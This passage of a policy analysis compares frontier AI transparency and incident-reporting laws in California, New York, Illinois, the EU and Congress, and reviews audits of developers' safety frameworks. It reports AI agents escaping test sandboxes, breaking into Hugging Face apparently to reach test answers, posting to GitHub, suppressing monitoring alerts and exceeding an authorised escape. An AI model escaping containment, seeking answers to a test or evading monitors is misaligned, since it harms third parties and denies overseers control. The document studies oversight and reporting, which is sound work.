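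| Thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where to set them, and whether to have several tiers |
| Mitigations based on the assessments | How strong they must be |
| Review of assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | Who can say no, and what counts as "extensively" |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | How much to use them |
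| Updates to the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | What counts as a substantial modification |
| Security of unreleased weights | Which protections to use, and whether to name the firm that hosts the weights |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to look for them |
| Internal governance to make sure all this happens | Which people or committees are responsible |
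| Catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get round oversight | How to assess it |

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This lets investigators compare versions of the framework over time. If a company raises a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, investigators can see both the change and the company's stated reason.

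The transparency report covers one model. In it, every frontier developer must give seven basic facts: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

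The law requires a kind of test result, since red-teaming will usually be part of an assessment, but only in summary. A developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs saying that it tested for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, that the model stayed below each threshold, and that one outside firm took part in the biological tests. Readers would get the conclusion and a bare outline of the results, but not the evidence. The developer may also redact some of what it publishes.

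A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The word "any" leaves a gap, because a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise. But its framework must describe how it assesses such risk, so an official could ask why it had stopped.

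New York copied most of California's text, with a few important changes in wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A company needs the agreement of an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to submit its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies.

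The bigger difference is the New York office's power to make rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power, without new legislation, to require developers to report the number of attempts, the model version and the state of the safeguards for each red-team result. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services such broad power. New York's advantage is only potential for now, and a developer might challenge a rule that went much beyond the statute's list.

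The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill repeats California's framework topics almost word for word. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists transparency reports and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments among the duties in the final bill. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that developers must also submit risk assessments to state officials. The framework duty does not start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

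Illinois adds an annual independent audit, also from January 2028. The auditor must report on whether the developer has complied with the law's framework section and make recommendations. This should catch a company that promised 300 attempts and made 40, but it may not catch one that promised only 40. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes "compliance assurance", which tests whether a developer keeps to its framework, from "adequacy assurance", which tests whether the framework is good enough. ARI would let accredited private firms do some compliance assurance but would always reserve adequacy assurance for government. An Illinois auditor has no outside standard of adequacy to apply, because the state hasn't set one.

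### What the EU requires

The EU Act requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation for any general-purpose model must include its architecture and number of parameters, the design of the training process, the data, and the computation and energy used. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics, and, where applicable, any adversarial testing it carried out or commissioned. The Annex gives red-teaming as an example of such testing, which SB 53's disclosure section leaves out.

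Companies that signed the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a "model report", normally by the time they put the model on the European market. Measure 7 of the Code lists the required contents, which closely match the four-part distinction. A signatory must explain why it considers the risk acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must give its evaluation results and some of the evidence, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the access and resources the evaluators had.

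Five sample transcripts show an official what a test looked like, but they are a weak check on the scoring. If the graders wrongly marked three of 300 attempts as failures, five random transcripts would include one of those three only about 5 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more transcripts, and should do so for any result close to a threshold.

The Code has the most extensive provisions on testing conditions. According to Kodama and Chen, evaluators should have, where the risk assessment calls for it, enough access to the model, possibly including a version with minimal safeguards; documentation such as training data and earlier results; computing power, staff and engineering help; and enough time, with at least 20 business days recommended before release. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators on the same terms, unless the new model counts as "similarly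 safe or safer" than one already assessed. In California, a large developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that fact.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team results | Only within a summary of risk assessments | Same, unless the state office adds rules | Only within a summary of risk assessments | Results, methods and sample outputs |
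| Outside testers | Developer discloses how far they took part | Same | Framework describes their use; yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Normally required, with adequate time and access |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | Not required separately | Not required separately | Not required separately | Required, with the conditions that would undermine them |
| Who sees the model report | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most |

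The last row shows the drawback of the EU's extra detail. A researcher in Toronto can read what a company publishes under SB 53 and object to it, but can't read the fuller report in Brussels. The European arrangement is clearly better for deciding whether to demand a fix or delay a release, because the officials who decide have the evidence. It is less clear that it is better for revising the law, since that debate depends on people outside government being able to check and compare the evidence. A regulator could meet both needs by requiring a short public table for each test (version, tools, attempts, successes, safeguards, threshold), which wouldn't teach anyone how to make a weapon, and keeping the transcripts confidential.

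### Models in use inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before a release triggers most of these duties. Developers often use such a model to write the code and produce the training data for its successor. A model with access to the training system could insert flaws into that code or corrupt the data if its goals were wrong or someone had tampered with it, and no outside user would be able to notice.

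California and New York require summaries of this risk, and the EU Code's model report must describe how the company has used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose, and their April 2026 paper proposes a list. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged" tasks such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This definition is sensible because a narrower one, limited to models available only inside the company, would drop a model from the reports on the day of its launch, even if the company was still using it to develop the next model.

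Charnock and colleagues list four categories of disclosure. On capabilities, a company would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, where the internal models are far ahead, how they score on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and what share of its internal inference runs on them. One objection is that the inference figures reveal strategy. A rival that sees a competitor shifting computing power towards internal research may hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish only normalised figures and give the rest to regulators in confidence. They concede that some of the benchmarks may be close to saturation, with the best models scoring near the top, so the scores may soon fail to show a further jump in ability.

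The usage category covers the models' tasks, how long they typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Companies worry that disclosing this information will expose their workflows and bring bad publicity. Describing usage in general terms addresses the first worry. Nothing fully removes the second, according to the paper, because a regulator may dislike what it learns, but that possibility is a reason to have the disclosure.

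Safety mitigations are the most delicate category to disclose. A company would describe its monitoring, logging and human checks, explain how it had tried to defeat them, and report scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves and are mostly safe to publish, from safeguards such as monitors and classifiers, where details could help an attacker or a misbehaving model. Outside testers can help find weaknesses in these safeguards. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

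Governance includes which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, which model behaviours it watches for, and what it will do if it sees them. The paper warns that, as with any disclosure requirement, a company may look less hard if it must publish what it finds. It also warns that a company might point to a competitor's weaker rules to justify its own.

Since companies won't do everything at once, the paper picks four disclosures to start with:

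- the behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses
- how far internal models' capabilities diverge from those of public ones
- the mitigations in place
- the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews, and how

The paper lists these items partly because they are easy and fairly harmless to disclose. The list omits stress test results, which are more useful than an inventory of mitigations to an official deciding whether to demand a fix, because a company can truthfully list a monitor that fails half the time.

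The paper recommends that companies report every 90 days or whenever their internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. It suggests treating a change as significant if it invalidates the company's earlier safety case, a structured argument that the use is safe. If little had changed in a quarter, the company would need to submit only a short confirmation. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that the company decides when its own safety case is no longer valid.

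Charnock and colleagues also accept that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the written record could later be used against them. This is too optimistic, because a record deters false statements only if someone has a fair chance of discovering the truth. For internal models, that person would usually have to be an employee or an evaluator with deep access. The paper mentions a better remedy, a joint assessment of internal-deployment risk in which METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

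### Reporting AI's part in building new models

People worry most about developers using models internally for AI research. If models do a growing share of the work of building better models, capabilities may advance faster than anyone can revise a standard. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, report that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this process through international coordination. To do that, officials would need a way to measure how quickly the process is moving.

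Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants to make the measurements compulsory. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 26 October that a framework from the group would give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. ARI had described how such a duty could work in its August blueprint, which borrows from the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each covered developer would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research.

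The August design relies on measures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. A company's own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours its models replaced, would only supplement them. This priority is right because a computing log is much harder to manipulate than an estimate of saved labour. But computing power is only a rough guide to how important the work is. An agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the reward code used to train the next model may matter more than a thousand agents running routine tests for hours.

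Each filing would also report on human review, using a set definition of meaningful oversight. The conditions include whether people can and do intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research work, and whether the volume and speed of the output still allow a real check of each action. They also include whether the supervisor has the information to verify that the system is safe, and whether the review rules keep people in material control of decisions. Companies would support this with sampling rates, the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined.

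Sampling rates, like clean test runs, are easy to overrate because both can miss rare problems. If models make 50,000 changes to a company's code in a quarter, five of them harmful, and staff review a random 2 per cent, they will read 1,000 changes but have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one of the harmful five. They would still have to recognise it. A regulator would want to know how the company chose the sample as well as its size, because checking every change to the most sensitive code would do much more good than checking a random 2 per cent of all changes.

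ARI would keep the filings confidential, with public summaries only of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight. A periodic government report would aggregate the rest. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure alone. If companies expected to be punished for reporting heavy automation, they would have a reason to define automation narrowly. ARI also argues that the filings would help settle whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration or stalls. Companies now hold most of the evidence on this and have an incentive to keep it private.

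Fist and colleagues want a wider range of information. Their proposals, presented in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, list five categories: the science of general AI progress, AI's ability to do specific research tasks, each company's progress towards automation, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that define how its models should behave. The first two are largely scientific findings, much of which companies could publish without revealing how far they had automated their own laboratories.

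A more modest bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would also give federal evaluators authority to request developers' internal metrics on AI-driven development. But Representative Pat Harrigan's office said, according to MeriTalk, that participation in the evaluations would remain voluntary and that the bill would create no new mandates. A developer with alarming figures could therefore decline to take part.

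## Which incidents must be reported

California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines the term so narrowly that they don't always have to report losing control of a model or having its weights stolen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems, and the law probably didn't require OpenAI to tell the state.

### The definitions

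A legislative analysis of the near-final bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
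- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Three of the four kinds of incident must be reported only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The fourth, deception, must be reported even if no one has been harmed, unless it happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exemption, developers would have to report their own successful tests.

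Legislators added this condition late. The committee lists it among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The condition also weakens the law's emergency deadline. A developer normally has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer loses control of a model that is likely to kill someone tomorrow but hasn't hurt anyone yet, the developer doesn't have to report it within 24 hours.

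New York's categories closely follow California's. Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI notes that Illinois's law also covers incident reporting.

Under the EU Act, a "serious incident" is one that results in a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have actually occurred, but harm to one person is enough. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. The July U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act keeps California's four categories but no longer requires injury for two of them.

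| | California | EU Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Only if someone dies or is injured | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Loss of control | Only if someone dies or is injured | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm | Yes | Yes, and much smaller harms | Yes |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate category | Same as California |
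| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | AI Office | Commerce Department; law enforcement for 24-hour reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

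According to Kodama and Chen, the Code gives companies two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include a root-cause analysis and the chain of events. California requires much less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

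California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote sets a fine only for a "large frontier developer" that fails to do so. A start-up with a frontier model and revenue below $500 million must report incidents but doesn't face that fine.

The public will learn little from any of these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing went wrong or the problems that occurred didn't meet the definition. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to send Congress a similar summary starting in 2028, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive the individual reports.

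### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability, with their safety filters switched off to get an accurate measurement. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test.

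The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. A letter from several states to OpenAI, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion. OpenAI didn't notice until well after that, by which time the FBI had been told, according to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

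Under California's definition, OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or been injured. The conduct also fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. But that definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the harm reported so far is far below either threshold.

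The remaining category is deception. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to this category, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED therefore goes too far in writing that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI was testing hacking skill, and nobody had asked the models to defeat the company's own containment. It is harder to say whether exploiting a technical flaw is a "deceptive technique" at all. Exploiting a flaw doesn't in itself deceive anyone, though it would be different if the agents had also hidden what they were doing from OpenAI's monitors. The state would also have to show that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which seems easier. OpenAI probably had no duty to report, but its lawyers couldn't have been certain.

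Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe one had occurred. The EU Code probably required a report within five days, since OpenAI has signed it and an attack on another company's servers is a cybersecurity breach under any ordinary reading of the term. The Act mainly covers models on the market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. However, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not the pre-release model, also took part.

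All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that spots an escape within minutes, and a company that never notices has nothing to report. An incident rule needs a monitoring requirement, or it will mostly bind developers that already monitor closely.

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad duty in American law to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but an incident can endanger other people without being material to investors. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, but those laws protect the people whose data leaks and don't require companies to explain how an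 AI agent got loose.

OpenAI therefore largely chose what to disclose, at least in the United States. It published its account on 21 July, and KQED reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. In August it promised the relevant authorities a technical report. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Senator Wiener told KQED in July that the law was still strong, but by September he called its failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

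### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also seeks civil penalties.

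The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It describes similar attacks by OpenAI's agents on other targets, including foreign government health databases, and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents obtained administrator-level access.

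The most important allegation for incident reporting is that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Bonta, via CNBC, describing these as incidents "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites". According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

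OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. Both accounts can be partly right, since a company can write at length about its most famous incident and still say very little about the other 80. No court has ruled on the allegations. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the state with the country's first frontier AI law learned how often such incidents were happening by investigating, after one of them had become world news.

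### A near miss and an outage

The day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model because the model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED's account mentions no damage. California wouldn't require OpenAI to report this as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt. The incident would count as deception only if the model had used deception to escape and had shown an increased risk of catastrophe. The EU Code would probably not cover the incident unless the escape itself amounted to a serious breach. The FRONTIER Act would require a report, because a loss of control is enough to trigger its reporting requirement.

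However, the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", and some incidents are hard to classify. KQED describes a test in April in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off computer system and send word once it was out. The model did so, then went on to reach the wider internet. Few people would call the escape a loss of control, since the researcher had asked for it, but the researcher hadn't asked the model to go any further.

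These rules mostly do not cover service outages. On 10 June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, disrupting ChatGPT for more than ten hours. The same outage today would fit none of the categories in California's law or the FRONTIER Act, because it would not involve stolen weights, loss of control of a model or deception by one. Even if a hospital relied on the service and a patient died, the outage would not be reportable in California unless the death resulted from a weight breach, a loss of control or a catastrophe large enough to meet the statute's threshold.

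The EU definition could cover that death because it includes harm that an AI system's malfunction causes indirectly. It could also cover the disruption to the hospital, but only if the disruption is "irreversible", and outages usually end. The Code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure is therefore less useful for outages than it sounds.

### The case for reporting near misses

Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The main argument for reporting them is that serious accidents are too rare to learn from in time. Suppose one in 300 escapes from containment causes serious harm. After 80 escapes, the chance that none has caused serious harm is (299/300)^80, or about 77 per cent. A regulator told only about serious harm would probably have received no reports, and might reasonably conclude that containment was working.

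Commercial aviation learned to share reports of near misses after a fatal crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly cleared the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it so that pilots wouldn't have to report their mistakes to their own regulator. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

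AI developers are in a similar position to the airlines of 1974. If one laboratory finds that its agents can escape through a particular weakness, others may have the same weakness, but they currently learn about it only if the first laboratory decides to tell them. Merken and Scarcella note that Anthropic, too, has reported that its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

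Aviation also provides the best evidence for the objection that nobody will read the reports. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The data existed before the collision, but the FAA did not act on the pattern in time.

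SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services, which is used to handling floods and wildfires, to review every report a developer submits. The workload would still be manageable if the reporting rule were sensibly written. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year, and each incident took an analyst two days to review, the reviews would take 800 working days a year, which is enough work for about four people. They would need to know a good deal about AI agents and would be expensive, but hiring four such people is a fairly small problem.

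A reporting threshold that covered every blocked attempt would produce thousands of useless filings, because AI agents constantly try things they shouldn't. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department set the thresholds in consultation with developers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, and Commerce would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. A workable threshold might require an individual report whenever a model reaches an outside system without permission, disables its monitoring or gains access to its own weights. For attempts that safeguards stopped, developers might report only a quarterly count.

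Fear of liability is the most serious objection, and the California suit has made it stronger. Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's publications, including an October report that its internal agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and a later paper on how hard capable models are to supervise. The complaint therefore gives companies a reason to publish less. A duty to report limits that choice, but a company that expects every report to be used against it in court will describe its incidents as vaguely as the law allows, or avoid looking for them.

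The FAA's bargain protects individual pilots who make honest mistakes. It can't simply be copied for AI, because a developer whose agents break into someone else's servers must answer to the party it harmed. A narrower protection would suit AI better. If a company promptly and fully reported a near miss, the state could agree not to use the report as evidence against it, though investigators could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Companies would lose the protection if they reported late, left out something material or had caused actual harm. Under those terms, OpenAI would have had good reason to report the GitHub escape, and Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in.

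## How informative published reports have been, and who checks them

A safety report should be complete, informative and true, and each quality needs its own check. A report is complete if it covers everything the law lists, which anyone can check against the list. It is informative if a reader can use it to predict what the developer will do or to judge how dangerous a model is. Checking whether it is true usually requires records that only the developer holds.

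One statement in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was probably true but not very informative. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, the evaluator that read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. That seems right, because "not yet by a factor of 2" could also describe a speed-up of 1.2.

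Several groups have measured how complete and informative developers' publications are. They rely mainly on what the companies publish or tell them, so they can rarely verify it.

### Audits of frameworks and disclosure

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to write one. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted by importance. A score of 0 meant that the company didn't mention the subject.

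Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. Most companies could improve a good deal by adopting provisions their competitors already have. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion would score 51 per cent overall, almost three times the median, and 75 per cent in governance, where the median is 20. The paper concedes that low scores may be natural at this stage, and it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power.

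The weakest areas are ones a regulator would care about most. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on unmeasurable terms like "severe". Almost none had a process for finding kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. Seven gave internal audit no role. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development.

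Stelling and colleagues recorded whether a commitment was present, so a high score would not show that a company's safety practices are good or that it keeps its commitments. A company could earn points for a danger threshold set too high ever to be triggered. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The scores also describe frameworks from before SB 53 took effect, and companies have since replaced some of them.

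*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about the data and computing power that went into their main model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies tended to report their tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has already seen the answers will score too well.

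The average was 58 in 2024, and the paper treats the fall since then as a reversal of earlier progress. The real decline is probably smaller. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the team added indicators and made several others stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, and they got 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four, the average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half the fall. The drop in cooperation is clearer evidence of a retreat. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

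IBM's score of 95 shows that a company selling to businesses can disclose almost everything on the index's list and stay in business. It doesn't show that IBM's models are safer than anyone else's, because companies earn points for disclosing a fact whether it is reassuring or alarming. The 2023 and 2024 editions scored companies on whether they disclosed who owned the hardware used for training, which is the closest any of these audits came to covering infrastructure.

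Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks only at what 13 providers publish about their models' effects after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the transparency report's two authors reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, checking among other things whether companies shared usage information and reported incidents. They found uneven progress and warned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information to officials in private. California's incident reports and the EU's model reports fit this pattern, so audits based on public documents may become less useful even if developers disclose more in total.

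### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades companies on their overall safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. They gave letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

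| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | D- |

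Four of the eight companies graded both times did worse in the summer, and only Meta did better. Part of the decline may be due to two indicators the institute added to the index, on major safety incidents and military use. But the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

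The leading companies scored higher on information sharing than they did overall, so a company can be fairly open about practices that reviewers consider inadequate. The grades also partly reflect the institute's views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company could publish everything and still lose credit for not signing it.

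OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with varied outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the month before the Hugging Face attack. The grade was defensible as a judgement on the range of OpenAI's tests, but not as evidence that the company could run them safely.

### Promises that change, and a disputed release

No one appears to have systematically audited the transparency reports that companies have published under SB 53 yet. The closest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), examines how companies revise their frameworks. It traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and asked whether a reader would learn what had changed from the company's own account of each revision.

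Under a strict test, 64 per cent of material changes to companies' commitments were silent, meaning that the company's account did not make clear which commitment, or class of commitments, had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient test, where a vague mention also counts as disclosure, the figure was 30 per cent. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict test, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

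This doesn't prove that companies hide bad news on purpose, since the staff who write a summary may not notice every consequence of an edit. The coding also calls for caution because a Claude model did the first pass, Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Repeated runs of the model did agree well with each other. Even the lenient figure would be a problem for a regulator who relied on the companies' summaries.

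SB 53 requires a justification for a material change, but the justification doesn't have to list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring that list. Anthropic already publishes a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, when it revises its main safety policy. In the one redlined revision that the study traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes. Without it, two of them would have counted as silent under the strict test. Producing a redline takes minutes, so the effort doesn't justify leaving it out.

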